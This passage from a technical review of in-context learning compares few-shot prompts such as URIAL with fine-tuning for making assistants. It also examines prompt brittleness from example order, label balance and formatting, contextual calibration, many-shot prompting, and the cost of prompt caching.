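The researchers took this as strong support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues had proposed earlier that year after turning a pretrained model into a good assistant by fine-tuning it on only 1,000 examples. According to the hypothesis, a model gets almost all its knowledge and abilities from pretraining, and assistant training mainly teaches it which formats and styles to use.

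The percentages don't fully support that conclusion, because at every position the base model was given the chat model's reply so far. After a sentence or two, it was continuing a text already in an assistant's voice, so the reply acted as a prompt. This would explain why the two models differed most at the start of a reply and progressively less after that. On its own, the base model might never have written that opening.

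A count of changed tokens also ignores how much each one matters. A reply that starts with "Sorry" will go very differently from one that starts with "Here". In a reply of 200 tokens, 8% is 16 tokens, which is plenty to change what the reply says. Later work on reasoning also shows that the number of changed tokens is a poor guide to how much a model's abilities have changed. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) found that reinforcement learning often left more than 80%, and as many as 98%, of token positions almost unchanged, while the models' performance improved significantly. *The Imitation Game* (2026) applied the 2023 method to similar models and found that fine-tuning on written solutions shifted more tokens than reinforcement learning did, but many of the extra shifts were in formatting and description.

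### Three examples in an assistant's style

If training mostly teaches style, a prompt that shows the style should come close to replacing the training. The same researchers wrote such a prompt, called URIAL. It contains a system prompt (a set of standing instructions) and three examples, totalling 1,011 tokens.

URIAL's examples cover types of renewable energy, how a detective can get a confession without violating a suspect's rights, and the best way to torture a friend who stole money. The replies open by engaging with the question, use numbered points where they suit the subject, and end with a summary. The reply about the friend offers comfort, explains what is wrong with the idea and suggests better ones. Unlike the fourteen conversations from 2021, URIAL includes an example response to a harmful request.

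OpenAI's models graded the replies to 1,000 requests from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. These are the averages:

| Base model | No examples | URIAL | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7b | – | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70b | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

GPT-4 scored 4.80 on the same test. Llama-2-7b scored only 3.18 with plain examples, without the restyling or the system prompt, and 3.72 with retrieved examples like Han's. Part of URIAL's lead may reflect a bias in the model judges, which the researchers warn may favour longer and politer answers. Replies averaged 200 words with URIAL and 87 with plain examples. The researchers also expected training to remain necessary for coding, mathematics and agents. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) similarly concludes that reasoning may be less superficial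 than style.

URIAL mixes examples with instructions, so the table doesn't show which of them helped. In *How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) separated the prompt into layout, system prompt and examples, and tried every combination on three sizes of Llama-2. The smallest model scored 1.91 with a bare request, 3.25 with the layout and system prompt, and 4.28 with the examples alone. Its lowest score with examples was higher than the 70-billion-weight model's highest score without them.

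The system prompt mattered more for safety. Adding it to the examples raised the smallest model's safety score from 4.17 to 5.00, while its helpfulness score fell from 4.36 to 4.25. In the largest model, the system prompt did not reduce helpfulness.

### Stronger models and second questions

URIAL's results suggested that training would matter less as base models improved. In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tested the prompt on more models, including the base version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had let them use. They used MT-Bench, in which a model answers a question and then a follow-up, and GPT-4 grades each answer from 1 to 10.

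| Model | URIAL, first answer | Tuned, first answer | URIAL, second answer | Tuned, second answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

Averaged over both answers, the base version of GPT-4 scored 6.50 with URIAL and the tuned version scored 8.99. Of the models Zhao and colleagues tried, only Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B v0.1 gave better first answers with URIAL than with tuning. The original study had used both models.

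The examples worked about as well with stronger models as with weaker ones. First answers with URIAL scored between about 7.5 and 8.0 in all four rows, while scores for the tuned versions went from about 7.3 to 9.0. Either developers became better at tuning, or the newer base models had abilities that three examples didn't bring out. The scores don't show which explanation is right, but both count against the idea that a strong base model makes training unnecessary.

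The second answers were much worse, and Zhao and colleagues suspected this was because each URIAL example ends after a single exchange. They added a follow-up question and answer to each one, and Llama-3.1-8B's score for second answers rose from 5.31 to 6.44. It reached 6.71 when they instead kept the original three examples unchanged and added three two-turn examples under a separate heading. This closed more than half of the gap to Meta's tuned version, which scored 7.73, so the weakness came largely from the lack of follow-up turns in this prompt rather than from few-shot prompting itself.

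Some of URIAL's success also came from its text-generation settings rather than its examples. In the original study, the program always picked the most likely token and penalised repetition. With those settings, Mistral-7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on first answers without examples and 7.00 with URIAL. Without examples, the model's score depended heavily on how randomly the program picked tokens. URIAL made the score much steadier, except when the program sampled from the whole distribution. The tuned version of the model gave good answers under every setting.

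Not every base model starts from such a high level. The Llama-2 models that Huang and colleagues tested answered bare requests very badly, and they also always took the most likely token. The difference may be that newer base models were pretrained on more assistant-like text.

### What happens when the answers don't fit

Random labels barely hurt accuracy on the classification tasks that Min and colleagues studied. Zhao and colleagues ran a comparable test on open-ended replies and found that the pairing of question and answer mattered a great deal. Six examples raised Llama-3.1-8B's score for first answers from 6.25 to 7.81. When they moved each answer to the next question, the score fell to 2.13. The prompt still contained every correct answer, but the examples now showed replies that ignored the question, and the model seems to have followed that pattern.

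Leaving out the questions hurt performance much less. With only the answers from URIAL's three examples, the model scored 6.83, close to the 6.95 it got with complete pairs. The three examples apparently showed the model what a reply looks like but very little about how to get from a question to its answer. With six examples, the gap was wider, at 7.81 for complete pairs and 6.98 for answers alone.

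First-turn answers improved until the prompt held between 10 and 30 randomly chosen examples, then levelled off. Choosing examples carefully helped as much as adding more. Adding one well-chosen example to URIAL's three raised Llama-3.1-8B's MT-Bench score from 6.95 to 7.61. However, Zhao and colleagues had picked that example by trying 100 candidates on MT-Bench itself, and the same prompts brought smaller and less consistent gains on another test.

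### Small models and other languages

Nearly all of this evidence is in English and comes from models with at least 7 billion weights. Ponce and Etchegoyhen (2025), in *In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning*, extended it to smaller models and to French, Spanish and Basque. They used the same 1,000 requests as the original URIAL study, translated where necessary. In English, GPT-4's average grades were as follows, leaving out safety:

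| Model | No examples | URIAL | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.45 | 3.85 | 4.62 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 3.78 | 4.27 | 4.29 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.99 | 2.70 | 4.20 |
| EuroLLM 1.7B | 1.68 | 2.96 | 3.28 |

URIAL almost matched tuning with EuroLLM 9B but was well behind it with both Llama models. Ponce and Etchegoyhen suggest that this is because Meta also trained its models on people's preferences between replies, while EuroLLM's developers did not. Examples in a prompt resemble the sample replies used in simple fine-tuning, so it makes sense that they would come closest to matching that kind of tuning. But preference training can't fully explain the gap, because URIAL slightly outscored Llama-2-70b-chat, which also had preference training.

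The averages for small models hide some useless replies. Ponce and Etchegoyhen counted replies that never ended or included unrequested computer code, faults that the judge did not always penalize. These made up about 24% of Llama 3.2 1B's replies without examples and 13% with URIAL, while the tuned version was more reliable.

The Basque model was Latxa, a version of Llama 3.1 8B that its developers had adapted to the language. It averaged 2.98 with no examples, 3.99 with URIAL and 4.57 after tuning. With URIAL, it kept to Basque almost as well as the tuned version did, at 4.89 against 4.93, and the difference in safety was not significant. The largest gap was in depth, where URIAL scored 3.55 and the tuned version 4.44.

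Safety did not always carry over to another language. In Spanish, the larger Llama model scored 3.69 for safety with URIAL, compared with 4.93 for the tuned version. Three examples were again too few, and using twelve raised the score to 4.85.

### What a prompt supplies and what training adds

In all these tests, examples can give a base model the form of an assistant's answer, a tone and a role to play. They leave its knowledge largely intact, sometimes more so than training does. On Natural Questions, the factual test also used on GPT-3, Huang and colleagues measured a score of 30.7 for the smallest Llama-2 base model, 27.5 for the same model with URIAL, and 18.6 for Meta's chat version. For the largest model, the corresponding scores were 42.2, 34.3 and 29.4.

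Fine-tuning was better at carrying a behaviour over to situations the examples didn't cover. Zhao and colleagues used the same single-exchange examples both as a prompt and as fine-tuning data. On Mistral-7B v0.2, the two methods gave equally good first answers with up to 50 examples. On Llama-3.1-8B, prompting was better with 3 to 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed at least 2,000 to match prompting's best result. *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) similarly reports that three examples in a prompt matched fine-tuning on 5,000.

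Second answers showed the opposite pattern. As the number of examples grew, fine-tuned models got better at answering follow-up questions, although no example contained one. Prompted models got worse, and eventually did worse than with no examples. Zhao and colleagues think that a prompted model copies the style of its examples too closely. This is reasonable for a model that predicts text, because twenty conversations that all end after one answer are good evidence that the next will too. Someone writing a few-shot prompt therefore has to show both the behaviour and the situations in which it should continue.

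The superficial alignment hypothesis would be easier to judge if it were exact about how much training adds. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, define this amount as the length of a computer program. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ,

C(T_δ | θ) = min { length of P : score of P on T, with access to θ, is at least δ }

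Here P is any program that can use the model. It may contain a prompt, data for fine-tuning or a set of changes to the weights, and its length in bits measures how much information someone must add to the model to reach the target. In these terms, the hypothesis is that short programs are enough for many difficult tasks. Nobody can compute the shortest program, so the team looked for the shortest they could find, which gives an upper limit on the minimum length.

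They tried this on three base models with 3 to 32 billion weights. Among very short programs, prompts with examples were usually the best choice, but the gains were modest. On a test of following precise instructions, each model scored best with a program of slightly more than 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes. That is tiny compared with the terabytes of pretraining data, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues count it in favour of the hypothesis. But a program of that size is also about 300 times as large as URIAL's entire prompt stored as plain text.

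Once developers had tuned the two smaller models, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little further difference. This may be partly because the tuning data included training material for the same tests. Still, the figures show how most assistant behaviour could come from pretraining even though three examples fall well short of eliciting all of it.

Studies of models' internals also give the hypothesis only partial support. *Represented but misread* (2026) swapped the internal states for a text between base and tuned versions of a model, and from the middle layers onward this did not change the model's judgement of the text. In some models, however, tuning reduced the information available at the point where the answer begins. Tuning left the model's representation of the text mostly unchanged but changed how the model used it to answer.

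## Why small changes to the examples change the result

A few-shot prompt is brittle if edits that keep the intended task the same still change the output. Such edits include swapping two examples, replacing one example with another of the same kind, and replacing a line break with a semicolon. On the inference account, the order, choice and formatting of the examples are all evidence about what comes next, even though the prompt's writer considers these details incidental.

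The output of a few-shot prompt is sensitive mainly to which examples are chosen, their order, the balance of their labels, and the punctuation or layout.

### The balance and order of labels

In *Calibrate Before Use* (2021), Zhao, Wallace and colleagues had a version of GPT-3 with 2.7 billion weights sort film reviews into positive and negative. The model got 88.5% of reviews right when a negative example came before a positive one, but 51.3%, about as good as guessing, when they reversed the two. With four examples, changing the order could move accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%.

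The model tended to choose whichever label was most common in the examples, which the team called majority-label bias. It also favoured labels near the end of the prompt, which they called recency bias. Recency bias could outweigh majority-label bias. After three positive examples followed by a negative one, the model labelled nearly 90% of the reviews negative.

Both biases also appeared when the model wrote its own answers. In a test of factual knowledge with four examples, 50.2% of its answers repeated one from the examples, although a repeat was correct only 24.7% of the time. A third bias, which came from training, was that GPT-3 generally favoured topics whose names are common on the web. When sorting texts into 14 equally common topics, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

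Some majority-label bias is reasonable. If three of four examples are positive, the next review is more likely to be positive, unless the writer chose the proportions arbitrarily. But four examples are weak evidence. Someone who began by treating every proportion of positive reviews as equally likely would now give the next one a 4/6 chance, or 67%, of being positive before reading it. GPT-3's bias was often much stronger than that.

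Recency bias is harder to justify, because the order of independent examples carries no information. But neighbouring passages in ordinary text tend to resemble each other, so a model trained on it may have learned to rely more on the most recent text. The attention heads that Gao and Gao found to suppress the most recent label may partly correct for this bias.

In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (2021), Lu, Bartolo and colleagues tested how the order of examples affects accuracy when the labels are balanced. They put four film reviews, two positive and two negative, in all 24 possible orders and tried them on models with 0.1 billion to 175 billion parameters. Some orders gave over 85% accuracy and others about 50%. Adding more examples raised accuracy, but it still varied a lot with the order.

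No order of the examples worked well on every model. One order scored 88.7% on the largest GPT-2 model but 51.6% on the next size down. Between two sizes of GPT-3, the scores of the 24 orders had a correlation of only 0.05. Advice such as "alternate the labels" therefore wouldn't have worked reliably, even within one family of models.

### The choice of examples and their layout

Examples can share features that their writer never noticed. If the positive reviews in a prompt happen to be longer than the negative ones, both length and sentiment predict the label. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites Schoch and Ji's finding that models learn to associate labels with input length. A different random choice of reviews would remove that pattern and might introduce another.

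Layout is a regularity too, since it repeats in every example. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) wrote a small grammar that generates equivalent layouts, for instance by turning "Passage:" into "PASSAGE:" or replacing the colon with a dash. They kept the examples and their order fixed and tried ten layouts for each of 53 tasks.

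The median gap between the best and worst layout was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest was 76 points, for Llama-2-13B. GPT-3.5 had a median gap of 6.4 points and a largest gap of 56. Gaps remained substantial with larger models, instruction-tuned models and prompts with more examples. A layout that suited one model often didn't suit another. When one model beat another by at least 2 points with one layout, changing the layout put the other model ahead by at least 2 points about 14% of the time.

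On the inference account, a layout suggests what kind of document the prompt is, and models trained on different text will associate different things with it. But to predict which layout will work, we would need to know how often each one appeared in the training text and what usually followed it.

### Contextual calibration

Zhao and colleagues noticed that the biases mostly shifted all of a model's probabilities in the same direction. With one prompt, GPT-3 labelled too many reviews positive when the cut-off was a 50% probability. Raising the cut-off to 68% gave 94% accuracy, so the model could tell positive reviews from negative ones even though the prompt had biased it towards answering "positive".

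Their correction, contextual calibration, estimates this tilt by running the same prompt with an input that has no content, such as "N/A" or an empty string. It then divides the probability of each label for the real input by its probability for the empty one, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. In symbols, for a prompt C, an input x and a label y,

q(y) ∝ p(y | C, x) / p(y | C, empty input)

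Suppose the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.7 for the empty input and 0.6 for a real review:

| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Real review | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Empty input | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| First row divided by second | 0.86 | 1.33 |
| Rescaled to add up to 1 | 0.39 | 0.61 |

The corrected answer is "negative", with a probability of about 0.61. Although the model favoured "positive" for this review, it did so less than it had for no review at all, so the review itself was evidence for "negative". In Bayesian terms, the division removes the prior that the prompt created and keeps the evidence from the input. (This is calibration in the sense of zeroing a weighing scale. It doesn't make a model's stated confidence match its accuracy.)

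The correction often helped a lot. When the largest GPT-3 model used four examples to sort news stories into four topics, the correction raised average accuracy from 61.0% to 85.9% and reduced the standard deviation across different sets of examples from 10.9 points to 1.3. But on the test of factual knowledge, the same model scored 62.0% before the correction and 61.8% after it.

Lu and colleagues found that the correction raised accuracy on GPT-2 but still left large differences between orders of the examples. The correction's effect also depends on the choice of empty input. With one example, accuracy on film reviews was 66.5% without the correction, 69.1% when the empty input was "the", and 79.4% when it was "the man".

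The method also assumes that an input with no content should make every label equally likely. If nine in ten real reviews are positive, the correction removes a useful preference for the positive label. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) reviews several later methods. One of them, Batch Calibration, estimates the bias from a batch of real, unlabelled inputs instead. Such corrections suit tasks with a short list of possible answers. For free text, Zhao and colleagues corrected only the first token, so their method does little to steer the tone or honesty of a long reply.

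### How brittle newer models are

Instruction tuning and scale have reduced some of these effects but not removed them. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured the effects of example order and example choice separately in 15 models, most with 0.5 to 27 billion weights. They gave each model ten sets of examples, each in ten orders, with equal numbers of every label in the classification tasks. On average, accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.0 points when the order changed and 2.3 points when the examples changed.

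With a standard deviation of 2 points, the best and worst of ten random orders would typically be about 6 points apart. In 2021, Lu and colleagues measured standard deviations of around 10 points on film reviews for several models of 1 to 3 billion weights. The tests and numbers of examples differ, so the comparison is rough, but the improvement looks real. Within model families, larger models were usually a little less sensitive to order. GPT-5 nano was an exception, and its standard deviation of 2.3 points was higher than that of most of the small open models. Li and colleagues didn't test the full-size GPT-5.

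Unusual punctuation can still cause much larger changes. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested 30 different characters as the separator between examples in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The gap between the best and worst separator was 18 to 29 points in three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion weights. GPT-4o scored 78.6% with "@" and 33.0% with "?". The standard deviation of its scores across all the separators was 8.8 points, so the question mark was an unusually bad choice. Scores for the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.1 varied at least as much as those for the 8-billion-weight version.

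Telling Qwen2.5-7B which separator to expect raised its score by 14.2 points. This fits the inference account, because the model no longer had to work out from the text where each example ended. A plain line break, probably the most familiar separator, also worked well.

Ordinary noise in a prompt affects the best models less. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) paraphrased multiple-choice questions or added typos, stray characters or extra remarks to them. Most of these tests used prompts without examples. The largest drop from each kind of change, averaged across the kinds, was 2.6 points for Claude Opus 4.5, 5.1 for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 11.5 for Llama-3.1-8B. Step-by-step reasoning barely helped Claude, reducing its loss under the most damaging word-level changes from 2.8 points to 2.4.

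Some of the measured brittleness comes from how answers are scored. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, gave seven models the same questions in 12 differently worded templates. Gemma-2's accuracy on one science test had a standard deviation of 28 points across templates when a program compared the probabilities of the answer options, but half a point when another model judged the written answers. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) similarly finds that much of format's effect on accuracy comes from answers that the scoring program can't read.

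This objection is strongest for wording and answer format, which Hua and colleagues varied. It doesn't explain why GPT-3 called nearly every review negative after one negative example. Stable averages can also hide changes in individual answers. When people checked a sample of the answers, only 73% of questions had the same verdict under all 12 templates. Sadrieh likewise found that a template was rarely best or worst for every question, and attributed 54% of the variability on individual questions to how the phrasing interacted with the question.

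The balance of labels in the examples still matters. *BiasICL* (2025) tested models that read medical images and found that the rate at which they diagnosed a condition rose almost linearly with the share of positive examples. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) studied a model that accepts or rejects other models' answers. Examples skewed towards acceptance made it accept far too many answers, while an equal skew towards rejection did little harm. The model was already lenient, so the first skew increased its leniency and the second offset it.

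Newer models also weigh evidence unequally by position. Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Does Every Instance Count Equally?*, gave 15 models up to 2,000 short texts and asked which of two labels fitted the majority. The texts had no labels, so this wasn't few-shot prompting, but the task also required models to combine many items of equal importance. With 2,000 texts and a 55% majority, every model, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, was at least 40 points more accurate with the best ordering of the texts than with the worst. Models usually did best when the majority came first, whereas GPT-3 had favoured what came last.

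### When one example contradicts the rest

A mistake in a single example can harm the result more than the example's share of the prompt would suggest. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) used tasks that models can't do without examples. In one task, each example is an arithmetic problem with the operator hidden, and the model has to work out which operation it stands for, such as addition or multiplication. The team changed one example's answer to fit a different operator.

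Including one wrong example lowered accuracy by 16 points on average, and by as much as 58, across four models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights. Accuracy fell even when the prompt also had seven correct examples. Of the answers that changed from right to wrong in Qwen3-4B, 81% followed the wrong example's rule.

A model that treated the odd example as a mistake should hardly have changed its answer. If each example triples the odds for its own rule, seven examples against one give the majority rule odds of 3⁶, or 729 to 1. A model that treated the rule as varying from line to line would follow the odd example about one time in eight. That would produce losses close to the average, but it wouldn't explain a loss of 58 points or why the odd example's position mattered.

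The way the models distribute attention partly explains this. Jiao and colleagues found signs of both rules in the models' middle layers, but a strong preference for an answer emerged only in the late layers. Some attention heads in the early and middle layers gave certain positions far more weight than others, regardless of what those positions contained. The contributions of some later heads then shifted towards the wrong rule. Disabling a few of these heads improved accuracy by more than 10%.

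Random labels barely hurt performance in the tasks that Min and colleagues studied, where the model could use what it already knew. Here it had only the examples. A prompt for an unusual behaviour is closer to the second case, so one example reply that shows the old behaviour could cancel much of the effect of the others.

### Whether careful selection is a cure

Choosing examples well improves accuracy, which gives some support to the argument that brittleness is a problem only for careless prompts and that a good set of examples in a good order will work. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Easier to Judge than to Find*, compared methods on five classification tasks with Llama 3-8B. Accuracy averaged 66.4% with no examples, 73.3% with random ones, and 74.8% with examples retrieved for their similarity to the input. Their own method reached 77.6%.

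Finding good examples takes work, however. A pool of 1,000 candidates gives about 10²⁴ ordered prompts of eight examples, far too many to try. Wang and colleagues trained small models to predict whether a given set would work for a given input, then used their predictions to choose among random sets. If one set in ten works, ten random sets have a 65% chance of including a good one. To train the small models, the team had to run the language model on labelled inputs, each with many random sets of examples.

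In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) objected that this kind of selection gives up the method's main advantage. If a researcher chooses a five-example prompt by testing candidates on hundreds of labelled inputs, the result depends on all of those inputs and should be compared with methods that train on them. Perez and colleagues called selection that uses only the examples in hand true few-shot learning, and tested how well it works.

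Researchers tested nine models on 41 kinds of fact, such as people's birthplaces, with five examples and an average of 12 possible prompt wordings for each kind. To score a wording, they hid one example, measured how well the model predicted it from the other four, and repeated this for each example. This method, called cross-validation, closed only 20 to 40% of the gap between an average wording and the best one. For most model sizes, the chosen wording had about a 56% chance of beating the average. About 27% of the time, it lowered accuracy by around 13%.

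Lu and colleagues found a method that partly avoids the need for labels. They had the model generate new inputs in the style of its examples, then preferred the example orders that spread its predictions on those inputs evenly across the labels. This avoided the worst orders, which tended to produce the same label almost every time, and improved accuracy by a relative 13% across 11 tasks. Like contextual calibration, the method works best when the correct labels are about equally common.

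The objection is strong against claims about how much a model can learn from five examples. It matters less to a company that will use one prompt millions of times and can afford to label some test inputs. Li and colleagues found that about 250 labelled inputs were enough to choose an order for the examples that was close to the best available. The comparison on Llama-3.1-8B suggests that fine-tuning on the same 250 inputs might well do worse.

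But the choice doesn't carry over well. An order that Li and colleagues chose for one set of mathematics problems did no better than a random order on another. When examples are meant to guide an assistant's general behaviour, the test inputs can't cover everything users will ask, and someone has to judge whole replies instead of checking labels. For example, researchers chose an extra example for URIAL by its MT-Bench score, but such gains shrank on another test.

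## How many examples it takes and what they cost

The fourteen conversations in Anthropic's 2021 prompt took up about 6,700 tokens, or 82% of the model's 8,192-token context window. That left Askell and colleagues about 1,500 tokens for other text. They also pointed out that processing such a prompt takes computing time and memory whenever the model writes a reply.

Context windows are now over a hundred times as large. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives that model's window as 1,050,000 tokens, and *Claude Debuts Another Opus* lists up to 1 million for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The fourteen conversations would fill less than 1% of either. A few dozen examples now fit easily, but long prompts still cost money and take time to process, and adding more examples may not help.

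### Which tasks reward hundreds of examples

In 2024, Agarwal and colleagues at Google made the first systematic study of prompts with hundreds of examples, using Gemini 1.5 Pro. According to *AdapShot* (2026), they found substantial improvements over few-shot prompts. They also had the model write the reasoning for the examples and kept only the reasoning that led to a correct answer, which reduced the need for human-written reasoning.

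Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, ran similar tests on small open models, mostly versions of Llama-2. The models sorted short texts into between 6 and 151 categories. For a version with an 80,000-token window, going from 10 examples to 1,000 raised accuracy by an average of 36.8 points across five datasets. Each example was about 20 to 27 tokens long, so a thousand took up less than 30,000 tokens.

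The long prompts were also less sensitive to the order and choice of examples. Reordering 1,000 examples changed less than half as many answers as reordering 10. On a set of banking questions, choosing examples that resembled each new question raised accuracy by 51.5 points with one example but only 4.9 with 1,500. However, grouping the examples by label, which made little difference in short prompts, lowered accuracy by 25.7 points in a prompt with 1,169 examples.

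To find out why more examples helped, Bertsch and colleagues limited which examples could influence one another. The model processed each example using only a few nearby blocks of examples and the first block in the prompt, but it could still use every example when processing the new input. With blocks of 50 examples, the model kept 95% of its accuracy on the banking questions. They concluded that the model mainly finds and uses relevant examples, rather than combining the whole set into a more refined rule.

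Tasks with many categories should benefit most from extra examples, because a prompt needs at least 151 examples to show each of 151 labels once, while two can cover a yes-or-no task. In *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), which tested models at detecting illicit promotion, accuracy at telling illicit texts from others levelled off at around 16 to 32 examples, but accuracy at sorting texts into several classes was still rising at 128. An assistant's general manner seems closer to the yes-or-no case, since replies to first questions stopped improving after 10 to 30 examples.

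Strong models also gain less when they can already do the task. Honda, Murakami and Zhang (2025), in *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet*, gave GPT-4.1 the reasoning tests that Agarwal and colleagues had used. With 100 or 150 examples in the prompt instead of 8, accuracy improved by more than one point on only eight tasks, where the average rose from 87.1% to 91.0%. Tests of mathematics and science showed no gain. On one mathematics test, the accuracy of a later version of Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 86.3% with 8 examples to 82.3% with 400.

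Sometimes the examples contain more information than a language model can use. *Do You Even Need More Data?* (2026) tested models on classifying rows of data tables, scoring them on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Qwen3-8B's score rose by 0.035 with the first four examples, but by only 0.021 between 16 and 64. TabPFN-3 Plus, a model designed for tables, rose from 0.696 with 4 examples to 0.845 with 64, and overtook every language model. Training can reduce this weakness. *MachineLearningLM* (2025) trained a language model on prompts with many examples, and its accuracy rose by over 15% between 8 and 512 examples, compared with about 4.7% for GPT-5-mini and 1.8% for o3-mini.

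A model may also stop benefiting from more examples long before its context window is full. In *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (2026), which covers languages with little training data, the gains levelled off between 16,000 and 65,000 tokens of examples, although the limit was 1 million. The paper suggests that the model's attention is spread too thinly, which would fit how the matching heads that Gao and Gao studied divide their attention. *AdapShot* cites a related 2025 result by Zou and colleagues. Models could handle 64,000 tokens when they only needed the examples most like the new input, but some got worse at 16,000 when they had to use every example.

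### When more examples lower accuracy

Tang, Tuncel and colleagues (2025), in *The Few-shot Dilemma*, use the term over-prompting for cases where extra examples make a model less accurate. They had seven instruction-tuned models classify software requirements, which are sentences describing what a program should do. The simpler task was to decide whether a requirement was functional (something the program does) or non-functional (such as speed or security). The harder task had 12 classes. A program chose up to 160 examples for each prompt by how similar their wording was to the new requirement, drawing from a pool in which rare classes were well represented.

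| Model | Two classes (PURE dataset) | Twelve classes (PROMISE dataset) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo | Best at about 5 to 20 examples, then a slow decline | No significant decline |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-4B | Best at about 5 to 20 examples, then a slow decline | Sharp decline |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Declined from the start | Sharp decline, especially beyond 80 examples |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Levelled off | Still improving between 120 and 160 examples |
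| Mistral-7B | Kept improving | Roughly steady |

With 10 to 20 examples, Llama-3.1-8B scored 95% on F1 on the two-class version of PROMISE, compared with 94% for the best fine-tuned model in the comparison. F1 is a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Llama-3.1-8B scored lower when given 160 examples.

Over-prompting does not happen in every model, since Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B behaved differently despite being about the same size. The way Tang and colleagues chose examples may also have contributed. The program took the most similar examples first, so the examples added to make a prompt longer were less relevant.

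Some of the decline may come from answers in the wrong format. Llama-3.2-3B often assigned several classes to one requirement, and Honda and colleagues found more formatting errors in GPT-4.1's answers when prompts were long. Bertsch and colleagues, who saw almost no decline, restricted their models' output to valid labels.

Tang and colleagues also relabelled the PROMISE requirements to match a newer industry standard with nine classes. Every model then reached its best score with fewer examples. The researchers suggest that the new classes were closer to what the models had already learned. The same prediction follows from the inference account, in which a task with a higher prior needs less evidence.

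Very long examples can lower accuracy. In one setting in *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026), replacing random examples with ones retrieved for the problem lowered accuracy from 68.1% to 26.5%. The retrieved examples were much longer, and the paper attributes the drop partly to their length and partly to the examples distracting the model from the problem. In another test, accuracy rose at first as the prompt grew longer, but eventually fell below its level with no examples.

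### What fifty examples cost

If a company sends 50 examples of 150 tokens each with every call to a model, the examples add 7,500 tokens per call. Without any discount, they cost 75 times as much as a 100-token instruction would.

Prompt caching reduces the difference. The provider stores the results of processing the start of a prompt and reuses them when another prompt starts with the same text. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives prices of $8 per million input tokens and $0.20 per million for cached ones. OpenAI charges $10 and $1 for GPT-6 Astra. With both companies, storing the text in the first place costs 25% more than ordinary input. The cost of 1,000 calls, leaving out the users' own messages and the replies, is then:

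| | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 50 examples, no caching | $60.00 | $75.00 |
| 50 examples, cached | $1.57 | $7.59 |
| 100-token instruction | $0.80 | $1.00 |

The cached figures cover storing the examples once and reusing them 999 times. The instruction is counted at full price because it may be too short to cache. Claude Opus 5, for example, caches only text of 512 tokens or more.

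With caching, the examples cost about twice as much as the instruction on Claude Fable 5.2 and nearly eight times as much on GPT-6 Astra. A thousand 200-token replies would cost $8 on Fable 5.2 and $10 on Astra, which is more than the cached examples cost on either model. This is recent for Anthropic's top models. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported in September that the company was cutting the price of reused text by 75%.

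The discount depends on how often the calls come. Anthropic keeps text for five minutes at the standard storage price, or for an hour at twice the normal input price. If every call came too late to reuse the stored text, the company would pay to store it again each time, and a thousand calls to Fable 5.2 would cost $75, more than without caching. OpenAI also charges more per token for very long prompts. Its input and cache prices for GPT-6 Astra double when a prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens.

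Caching also requires the examples to stay the same. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* that choosing new examples for each input, as Han did with Llama-2, prevents reuse. They instead used a small model to pick a single set for all inputs, made up of examples whose combined effect in training would resemble that of the full dataset. These sets beat random ones by about 4% on two models with 70 and 72 billion weights and by about 2% on five commercial models.

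Caching doesn't remove the delay from adding examples, because the model still has to attend to the stored examples for each token it writes. On one of Honda and colleagues' tasks, GPT-4.1 with caching took 158 seconds to get through the test questions with 8 examples and 288 seconds with 150. The time less than doubled, although the longer prompt had about 19 times as many tokens.

Honda and colleagues shortened prompts by having GPT-4.1 read all the examples once and write a "cheat sheet" of advice on the difficult cases. Later prompts contained only the cheat sheet and two examples to show the format. On the eight tasks that benefited from many examples, this gave 90.0% accuracy with about 2,000 tokens, compared with 91.0% with about 42,000 tokens of examples.

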